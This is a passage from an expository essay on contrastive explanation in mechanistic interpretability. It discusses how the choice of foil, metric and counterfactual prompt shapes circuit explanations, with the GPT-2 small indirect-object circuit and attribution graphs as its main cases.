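Miller has also defined contrastive explanation formally, using structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we set it to a new value and recalculate everything that depends on it. For a single variable X, and in simplified form, the definition says that "X = x rather than X = y" explains "P rather than Q" if

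1. P is true, Q is false, and X = x is at least part of a cause of P;
2. in some altered situation where Q is true, X = y is at least part of a cause of Q; and
3. x and y are different.

P and Q form the contrast in the effect, and x and y form the contrast in the cause. Lipton had left open whether the missing counterpart has to be something that would have helped to cause the foil, but Miller requires this in the second condition.

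As an illustration, take a program that labels pictures of small animals by counting three features, a cut-down version of an example in Miller's survey:

| Label | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The program counts six legs, two eyes and two wings in a picture and labels it "beetle". If someone asks why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", the answer is that the animal has two eyes rather than five. Its six legs were also a cause of the label, but they fail the third condition because a fly would need six legs too. When the foil is "spider", the legs, eyes and wings all meet the conditions. The more similar foil gives the shorter answer, as Lipton's remarks about history suggest.

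Miller's companion definition covers contrasts of parallels, comparing a cause in one actual situation with a cause in another.

### How much detail is enough?

A mechanistic explanation, a popular kind in the philosophy of neuroscience, accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and how they are organised. Critics say this approach implies that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that only relevant detail does, and that relevance depends on a contrast. They call a mechanism for P versus P′ "Salmon-complete", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, if it contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P versus P′" (quoted by Kohar in *Mechanistic explanatory texts*). Constitutively relevant factors belong to the mechanism that underlies the phenomenon, as opposed to the earlier events that led up to it.

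How much of a mechanism we need to know can depend on the question. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped even though it leaves out the gas molecules. The law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely.

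Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, describe a procedure that Kohár and Krickel developed from Craver and Kaplan's idea. Suppose we want to know why a certain neuron's electrical pulse always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. We find the mechanism that produces this peak and the mechanisms that would produce higher ones. We then list the differences between the actual mechanism and the most similar of the others, and keep only the differences that every mechanism for a higher peak shares. Without this last step, we might cite a feature found only in neurons that peak at 35 millivolts, which would not explain why the peak isn't 50 or 70.

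Krickel and colleagues call the procedure an ideal and say that practice is much messier. But the procedure shows how an explanation can be complete and still leave out most of a mechanism. For example, one hypothesis is that a signal passes between two groups of neurons because they are synchronised rather than unsynchronised. If that is right, the explanation need not include the number of neurons or the length of their fibres.

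By this standard, a circuit could completely explain why GPT-2 small chose "Mary" rather than "John" even if it omitted everything that makes a name likely at all. The last step would be hard, however, because the model could have come to favour "John" in many ways, and a comparison with one altered prompt reveals only one of them.

### Contrastive questions in AI

Miller's survey did much to introduce these ideas to AI researchers. He reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and listed four findings that he thought most people in AI did not know. The first was that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, often without stating Q. An AI system that explains itself to people would therefore have to infer which Q, or foil, they have in mind.

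Not everyone accepts that every why-question has a contrast. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber recognise plain questions with no foil, which people typically ask out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, whereas they usually ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Answering a plain question requires an unbroken causal chain.

*Explanation from Specification* focuses on the relevance relation, a different part of van Fraassen's theory. It proposes that users specify this relation and that the designer then build a program that produces explanations of that kind. For a network that classifies molecules, the user might want to see which part of a molecule the classification depends on. For simplicity, the paper reduces contrasts to the question of why the network gave this output "and not something else", although it says that the general version could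 be incorporated. By Gijsbers's rule, that question is at least as hard to answer as any question about the same output with a named foil.

*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) divides explanations of image classifiers into answers to "Why P?", "What if not P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is a named foil. The example for the first and third questions is a picture of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat beak. The explanation for "Why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's head and body, which an ornithologist would find unhelpful because flamingos have a similar body. The explanation for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S shape. If the foil is a fox, the explanation highlights the whole bird. The example for "What if not P?" is a picture of a bullmastiff and a cat. The question is what the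 network would have done without the dog, and the explanation highlights the cat.

These highlighted regions come from gradients, which measure how sensitive a network's calculations are to small changes in its input or internal values. AlRegib and Prabhushankar can obtain a contrast by changing the class label used in the calculation, without altering the picture. They say that their method does not test for causes as an intervention on the data would. It therefore specifies a contrast in the effect, spoonbill rather than flamingo, but does not test a contrast in the cause. Testing whether the neck makes the difference would require showing the network a spoonbill with an S-shaped neck.

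## Which question does the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small answer?

Wang and colleagues chose both kinds of contrast when they looked for the circuit behind the Mary sentence, although they did not describe them as parts of a question. Their score compares "Mary" with "John", and their interventions compare prompts where one name appears twice with prompts where every name appears once.

They published their study in 2022, on a model with some 117 million parameters (learned numbers) that OpenAI had released in 2019, but researchers still use the task to test new methods. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) call it one of the most studied tasks in the field and supply 40,000 prompts for it. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) used those prompts on models from four families. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and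 colleagues (2026) offer thirteen methods for finding circuits, seven of which they had so far validated only on GPT-2 and this task.

### The prompts

Each prompt introduces two people and then mentions one of them again. Wang and colleagues call the repeated name the subject and the other name the indirect object, because the subject is usually about to give the other person something. The task is to complete the prompt with the indirect object's name.

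"Interpretability in the Wild" builds its prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". A program fills in the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the place and object from a list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up token for token. Each template also has a version with the first two names swapped, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the first name. Two of the templates don't involve giving. In these, two people have a long argument, and afterwards one of them "said to" the other. All 15 templates end with "to", where a name is a natural continuation.

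Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject, and it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the indirect object was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other, so on a typical prompt the subject would have a probability of one or two percent. Most of the remaining probability must go to other words.

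The choice of alternatives therefore affects how good the model seems at the task. When Mueller and colleagues took GPT-2 small's most probable token as its answer, it was right on 92% of their prompts. This test is harder because the correct name must be more probable than every other token, not just one other name. The comparison with 99.3% is rough, since their prompts were different.

### An algorithm and 26 heads

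The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the circuit has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" attributes indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 components, all of them attention heads. At each token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the earlier ones, and takes most of its information from those it attends to most. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

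| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to produce a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
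| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are disabled |

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information about "John": which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. They found that the average logit difference was roughly

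2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each variable is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. The token variable is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. Position matters more. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Mueller and colleagues later found that the position signal fits best with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the token signal with head 8.10.

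### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching does not show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. To measure how a head directly affects some later part of the model, which they call the receiver, they

1. run the model on an original prompt and on a reference prompt, and store the internal values from both;
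2. run the original prompt again with the head's output taken from the reference prompt, while holding all other heads at their original values;
3. save the value that the receiver would now have; and
4. run the original prompt once more with that saved value in place, let everything after it respond normally, and record the logit difference.

Each result is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The reference prompt in each pair uses the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". It still calls for a name, but it has no repeated name to rule out.

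"Interpretability in the Wild" starts with the model's final output as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so the paper calls them name movers. It calls 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because patching them raised the difference. It then looks for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend, and finds the S-inhibition heads. Two more steps back lead to the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. At every step, the measure is a head's effect on the same logit difference.

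Wang and colleagues also used three-name prompts to compute the averages for ablation, separately for each template. Averages over the original prompts would still have carried the information that some name had appeared twice.

### Why so many heads?

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by ablating all the attention heads outside it. The resulting logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of it. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, came within about 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives little reason to prefer the larger circuit.

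The larger circuit is meant to satisfy a further requirement, completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. For every set of heads K in the circuit, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, its logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They selected eight of these as backup name movers, by a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary.

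The backup heads are therefore relevant largely to the question of why GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" after someone has disabled its name movers. That question has a different topic from "Why Mary rather than John?" because it is about a damaged model. But the backup heads may also be relevant to the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps instead of removing it, and measured ten later heads. In seven of them, the contribution to the logit difference changed linearly, rising as the signal fell. They conclude that the compensating heads already respond to the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation reveals this response rather than switching the heads on. They checked the fitted lines at intermediate steps within the range used for fitting, so other smooth curves might fit as well.

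The strongest response by far came from 10.7, a negative name mover. Wang and colleagues had speculated that such heads help the model hedge and so avoid large penalties for confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) gave a more specific account, in which head 10.7 lowers a token's logit if earlier components predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head can suppress a second "love" and make "war" more likely. They attribute 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism. In the Mary sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head suppresses the right answer. Removing the name movers leaves it with less to suppress. The two negative heads together account for 39% of the compensation.

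A negative head is a poor answer to "Why Mary rather than John?" because it favours "John". It would be a better answer to "Why is the logit difference 3.56 and not higher?" With both negative heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, which is more than the full model's. Wang and colleagues include these heads because they are trying to match the full model's logit difference, so heads that lower it matter as much as heads that raise it.

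The circuit does worst on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the gap between the circuit and the full model was small. But a greedy search, which adds heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common. The circuit is therefore much better supported as an account of the intact model than of how the model behaves when heads are removed.

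He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found a far smaller set of heads by asking a different question. They took a second prompt with a different repeated name, copied the outputs of a few heads at its last token into the original run, and checked whether the model now preferred the second prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, copying the outputs of three heads was enough to change the preference on more than 90% of prompt pairs. This does not contradict the earlier count. Because the rest of the model was running normally, they only needed to find the heads that carry the answer at the last token, not the heads that had worked it out.

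### Reconstructing the question

When they turn to testing the circuit, Wang and colleagues say that they have explained "how the model produces a high logit difference between IO and S", where IO is the indirect object and S the subject. They say "how" instead of "why", but a mechanism can answer a why-question if the relevance relation allows mechanisms. Their description of the experiment supplies most of the rest:

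| Part of the question | What Wang and colleagues chose |
|---|---|
| Topic | On average over the templates, GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject |
| Foil | It gives the subject the higher logit |
| Contrast between prompts | One of two names appears twice, rather than three names appearing once each |
| Relevance relation | Attention heads, at particular tokens, that affect the logit difference |
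| Background | The sentence calls for a name, and the rest of the model works as usual |

The topic of the why-question has to be an average, or at least a general tendency, because the model ranks the subject above the indirect object in 0.7% of cases. For those prompts, the question "Why did the model rank the indirect object higher?" has a false presupposition. The average describes the whole population of prompts, so an explanation of it need not fit every prompt.

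The foil is that the model prefers "John", but the reference prompts don't match it exactly, because a prompt about Anna, Paul and Kate contains nothing that favors "John" over "Mary". Patching from such a prompt can show that a head's output helps produce the preference for "Mary", but not that a different output would have produced a preference for "John". By Miller's definition, an explanation of "Mary rather than John" also needs a situation in which the altered cause leads to "John". The experiment that reversed both S-inhibition signals provides one, so it gives more direct evidence that the four S-inhibition heads make the difference between the two names than the three-name prompts do alone.

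The relevance relation excludes MLP layers, embeddings and the model's rescaling steps, all of which Wang and colleagues left intact. They concentrated on attention heads because only these move information from one token to another. This restriction is sensible, but the MLP layers also affect the result. Ablating the first one reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together lowered it to −1.1, so that the model favoured the subject. The 26 heads would therefore be an incomplete answer for someone who wanted every component that "Mary" depends on, even if they passed every test of completeness among heads.

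Some of the background assumptions are less secure than they appear in the table. To interpret the ablations, we have to assume that averaging over three-name prompts removes the information about repetition and leaves the grammar intact. We also have to assume that the model uses the same mechanism in all 15 templates, because otherwise the averages could combine several mechanisms.

### What the circuit leaves unexplained

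The paper's title, which includes the phrase "a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification", suggests the broader question of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. In every template, the indirect object is also the only name that appears once, so a model with no grasp of grammatical roles would do just as well by picking the unrepeated name.

Wang and colleagues also tested prompts that repeat the indirect object. Between the sentence that introduces the two people and the one about John's gift, they added another that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day". Mary is still the obvious recipient, but the three-step algorithm would now remove both names and have nothing to output. The model gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object in 23.4% of cases, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead,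 the subject had the higher logit in only 0.4% of cases, so the added length does not explain the change. These results support their account of how the model distinguishes the names, but they also show that the account is narrower than the paper's title. The indirect object still had the higher logit in most cases, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand how the model handles these prompts.

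Like the patch on the shopping prompts, the circuit does not explain why the model predicts a name at all, because averaging over the reference prompts preserves whatever the heads contribute to that prediction. The tests also do not show why the model prefers "Mary" to a name that is not in the sentence, such as "Susan". The name movers are probably part of the reason, since they copy names that appear in the prompt. But the score does not compare "Mary" with "Susan", so the 87% figure does not measure how much of that preference the circuit reproduces.

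With the same two names as alternatives, we can also ask why the model sometimes chooses the wrong one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choices with the full model's. When they replaced the other heads with average values, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. Restoring heads at 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate set of prompts, with little loss of agreement on prompts the model got right. An explanation of why GPT-2 small usually prefers "Mary" can therefore explain little about the cases in which it prefers "John".

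Finally, someone may want to know why GPT-2 small came to have this circuit, and the relevant facts would then be about training. Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation arises from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without it. The training recipe cannot be the whole answer in any case. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. By the same 90% standard, two runs needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five.

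## What does a logit difference leave out of the question?

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect one number, the logit difference between the two names, so the choice of that number helped to decide which heads could enter the circuit. It has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, and the total cancels when we compare two of them:

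p(Mary) / p(John) = exp(z_Mary) / exp(z_John) = exp(z_Mary − z_John)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

z_Mary − z_John = log( p(Mary) / p(John) )

The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. A component that adds the same amount to both logits leaves it unchanged, and so does one that alters only the logit of a third token. For example, if the two tokens are names and a component raises the logit of "the" by 10, both names could become very unlikely, but the odds between them would stay the same.

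In van Fraassen's terms, the logit difference sets a contrast class with two members, that the model favours "Mary" and that it favours "John". It describes how the model would choose if the next token had to be one of these names. Gijsbers thinks we can make this assumption when we ask a contrastive question. Under it, a logit difference of d gives "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d).

GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, which give the right name a 97% chance if the next word must be one of the two names. But about half of the model's probability goes to other words, and a complete explanation of the logit difference could leave all of them out. A model that gave the names probabilities of 0.7% and 0.02% would have the same odds but would almost never produce either name.

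The figure of 35 to 1 also needs some care because 3.56 is an average of logarithms, and converting it into odds gives the geometric mean of the odds across prompts. One prompt with enormous odds affects the geometric mean much less than the ordinary average. If the logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 6.12 on another, the mean is 3.56, which converts to 35 to 1, but the odds on the two prompts are about 2.7 to 1 and 455 to 1, which average 229 to 1.

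### A toy model

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens. Its logits start at 0 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 6 for "the". Component A adds 4 to both names, B adds 3 to "Mary", and C subtracts 1 from "John". The final logits are 7, 3 and 6, so the probabilities are 72% for "Mary", 1% for "John" and 27% for "the".

| Component | Contribution to "Mary" over "John" | Contribution to "Mary" over "the" |
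|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

If the foil is "John", A is irrelevant and the answer consists of B and C. If the foil is "the", A matters most and C is not part of the answer. Two researchers who used different foils would therefore report different circuits as the explanation of why the model produced "Mary", and both could be right. Keeping only B, the component they agree on, would not help, because B alone doesn't fully answer either question.

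### Other measures, other alternatives

Researchers who don't want to choose a foil can measure the logarithm of the probability of "Mary":

log p(Mary) = z_Mary − log Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so every other token is now an alternative, but the alternatives don't count equally. A small increase in another token's logit lowers log p(Mary) in proportion to that token's probability. In the toy model, "the" counts about 20 times as much as "John". Using the probability of "Mary" instead of its log changes the scale but keeps the same alternatives.

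Accuracy measures only whether "Mary" has the highest logit of any token. Any other token could in principle beat it, but accuracy depends only on whether the strongest rival does, not on the size of the lead.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions. If p is the full model's distribution and q is the distribution after an intervention, it is

D = Σ_s p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

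This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula doesn't single out any token. The topic is that the model produced this distribution, and the alternatives are all the other distributions it might have produced.

Removing one component at a time from the toy model gives these results:

| Removed | "Mary" minus "John" | log p(Mary) | p(Mary) | Top token | KL divergence |
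|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −0.33 | 72% | Mary | 0 |
| A | 4 | −3.05 | 5% | the | 1.66 |
| B | 1 | −2.17 | 11% | the | 1.01 |
| C | 3 | −0.35 | 71% | Mary | 0.01 |

Without A, the model gives "the" a probability of 95%, but the logit difference between the names is still 4. The other measures all change, and A is the most important component by log-probability and KL divergence.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, but relying on it every time can miss components that matter to the contrast between two names. C accounts for a quarter of the logit difference between the names, yet removing it changes the KL divergence by only 0.01, because "John" is unlikely with or without C. Gijsbers's rule that the broader answer covers the narrower one applies only to full explanations, which circuits rarely are. Researchers usually keep the components with the largest effects on their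 measure, so a circuit that accounted for 99% of the model's output by KL divergence could easily omit C.

### Why researchers prefer the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to calculate several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Like TransformerLens, they count the cancellation as an advantage. A is a nuisance for a researcher who wants to know about the choice between the names.

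They also argue that logits are closer than probabilities to how a transformer works. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so apart from the rescaling step, it also adds to the logit difference. A component that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty.

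The choice of measure can affect where in the model something seems to happen. In one patching experiment, GPT-2 medium was given the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer improved sharply at around layer 15, as its logit overtook those of the last few competing tokens, but rank didn't reflect the other changes. The answer's probability rose sharply at around layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. Log-probability hardly increased after that, because it levels off once the right answer is the model's top prediction.

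Heimersheim and Nanda's main warning about the logit difference is that damaging the model can raise it. The risk is greatest when researchers copy values from the original run into a run on the counterfactual prompt, where the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary". Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the counterfactual prompt and 4 on the original. A patch that broke the model so badly that every token had the same logit would bring the difference to 0. It would seem to have restored half of the behaviour, even though "Mary" would be no more likely than any of the tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately, because the difference alone cannot show whether the patch raised "Mary" or lowered "John".

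KL divergence has the different advantage of penalising any departure from the full model, including when a circuit does too well because it lacks the negative heads. But they point out that it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about.

### From a choice of token back to the prompt

A foil can also improve explanations that refer only to the words of the prompt. Yin and Neubig wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet studied contrastive explanations of language models. They adapted three existing methods for scoring how much each input token matters. One is erasure, which sets an input token to zero and measures how far the predicted token's score falls. The contrastive version subtracts the fall in the foil's score. If the scores are logits, the result is the change in the logit difference. The other two methods use gradients, and their contrastive versions replace the predicted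 token's score with the difference between its score and the foil's.

They first tested whether the methods identify the words that ought to matter. The BLiMP dataset contains pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where "Katherine" is the deciding word. They wrote rules to pick out such words for 12 of the dataset's 67 sets of pairs, covering five points of grammar, and applied the methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and to the similar GPT-Neo. The contrastive scores matched the deciding words better overall than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The contrastive scores' advantage tended to be greater when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

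They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. Each student saw ten pairs of words with forty sentences per pair, which produced 4,000 guesses in total.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 52.25% |
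| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 52.25% |

Naming the foil raised the students' accuracy by only about one and a half percentage points over the same method without a foil. When GPT-2 had made a mistake, even students with a contrastive explanation did barely better than chance. The test also suited contrastive explanations, since the students had to choose between the two words that these explanations compared.

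In their last experiment, Yin and Neubig tried 10,000 foils for each of a set of common words, across 500 sentences, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. With "he" as the predicted word, "she", "her" and "hers" fell into one group. With "man", one group contained "fruit", "ship", "glass" and other inanimate nouns. The word "black" had one group of foils made up mostly of colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". "Why black?" can therefore be a question about colour or about ethnicity, and different words in the prompt help to answer each. Within a group, the exact foil makes little difference to the explanation, so a contrast class can have many members without needing a separate explanation for each.

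Some circuit researchers build such groups into their measure. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study how models make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The book on the table", they subtract the total probability of all plural verbs from that of all singular verbs, which contrasts two kinds of verb instead of two particular verbs. Unlike a logit difference, this score also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. If all the verbs together have only 5% of the probability, the score cannot exceed 0.05. They preferred this score to KL divergence, which gave them numerical problems.

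Wu and colleagues describe the corresponding logit difference as the sum of the singular verbs' logits minus the sum of the plural verbs' logits. With more than one verb on each side, this is no longer the logarithm of the odds. Suppose two singular verbs have logits of 5 and 0, and two plural verbs have logits of 3 each. The sums are 5 and 6, so the plural verbs score higher, but a singular verb is nearly four times as likely as a plural one. If the groups differ in size, adding a constant to every logit changes the score but not the probabilities. To get the log odds, researchers would have to add up the probabilities within each group before taking the logarithm.

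### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for tracing an output back through a model without first choosing a foil or a second prompt. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of units called features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the output logits and error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. They hold the attention patterns fixed so that these amounts add up exactly.

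The graph traces the logits of likely next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), starts from the ten most probable tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. The default question is therefore a plain "Why this token?", asked about several tokens at once.

A single logit is an awkward thing to explain, because adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the model's output. One remedy is to subtract the mean logit of the whole vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

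z_Mary − (1/V) Σ_s z_s = (1/V) Σ_s (z_Mary − z_s)

so the result is the average of the logit differences between "Mary" and every token. This removes the arbitrary baseline, but it does not provide much of a foil. "John" now counts for no more than the most obscure fragment of a word. If the toy model had tens of thousands of other tokens that its components left alone, A would contribute almost 4 to this score and C almost nothing, which is very close to their contributions to the raw logit. With or without the subtraction, a graph for "Mary" would feature A prominently.

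One of Anthropic's examples has the same structure as the toy model. Their 18-layer test model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, including "basketball" and "football". The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the other path. Both paths help explain why the model produced "basketball". But if someone asks why it didn't produce "football", the first path should largely cancel, as A does, and the second should provide most of the answer.

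When both tokens are in the graph, a reader can compare them by subtracting the edges that lead to "football" from those that lead to "basketball". But full graphs are far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the outputs, weighting each output by its probability. In the toy model, C would have well under 1% of the influence, since it acts only on "John", and would be pruned first. A pruned graph can therefore be a good summary of why the model gave its most likely answer and still omit what suppressed a particular alternative.

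### Explaining what did not happen

Subtracting edges also can't recover a feature that was never active. Ameisen and colleagues call this a serious limitation, because a response sometimes depends on a feature being suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, they found features that promote a refusal to answer, and others, representing familiar people and questions, that suppress those refusal features. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is whatever kept the refusal features inactive. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they show neither the inactive refusal features nor why they were inactive.

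The same problem would arise in the toy model if C, instead of subtracting 1 from the logit of "John", stopped another component, D, from adding 1 to it. Removing C would still raise the logit of "John" by 1, but with C in place, D would contribute nothing and C would have no direct effect on either name's logit. A breakdown of the logit difference into contributions would miss both components, even with the right foil, because part of the answer to "Why not John?" may be that a component was stopped from contributing.

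Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. To narrow them down, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active for at least one of the two. They expect such pairs of prompts to be important in much future work. The method was attractive partly because it required no second prompt, but answering questions about what did not happen seems to require one.

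### Tracing a chosen difference

More recent tools let researchers choose what to trace. Hanna and colleagues let users start from any function of the logits, including the difference between two tokens' logits. Tan and colleagues always start from the logit difference between a wrong token and a better one, which they divide among the model's internal states, layer by layer, until they reach the words of the prompt.

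In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B was told to write a travel itinerary without commas but produced a comma where it could have written "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but it did not in the smaller model. In other tests, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to prevent the model's mistake, which suggests that the scores identify words the choice depends on.

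A well-chosen foil did not guarantee an answer, though. For many errors in mathematics, Tan and colleagues found no explanation in either the prompt or the graph. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4 and had to give the next digit. It ranked "0" above the correct digit, "1". Why it did so is a definite question, but they think answering it may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

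The topic of a why-question can be a fact about the model's internal state rather than its next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses attribution graphs but replaces the logit with the score of a probe, a simple detector that measures how strongly a concept is present in the residual stream. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the graphs still end in logits, but their internal nodes represent only what differs between a base model and a second model derived from it. These graphs suit the question of why one model succeeds where another fails, which the logit difference within one model does not address.

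Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, cites van Fraassen and Lipton for the idea that the foil fixes the answer, but he places the contrast between two prompts. If h is the model's final internal state, leaving aside the rescaling step, and w_t is the list of numbers that converts it into the logit of token t, then the logit difference is

h · (w_Mary − w_John)

A logit difference compares two tokens on one prompt. Tuomi instead subtracts the internal states for two prompts, h₁ − h₂, and looks at the result's effect on every token in the vocabulary. He used the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 and the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". In the middle layers, either state alone pointed to common words such as "not" and "more". The difference pointed to "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" in one direction, and to "grooming" and "Paw" in the other.

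A logit difference doesn't specify a second prompt, and Tuomi's method doesn't specify which output is the foil. Researchers can specify both by calculating (h₁ − h₂) · (w_Mary − w_John), which measures how much changing the prompt changes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

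## What does the choice of counterfactual prompt add to the question?

Activation patching can find a component only if the component's value differs between the original and counterfactual prompts, however much the model relies on it. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore determines the contrast in the cause.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's internal values reflect many things about the prompt at once, including that it is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence gives a location. An experimenter can pick out one of these by changing it and keeping the others fixed:

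| Original prompt | Second prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | The landmark, and the recall of facts about it |
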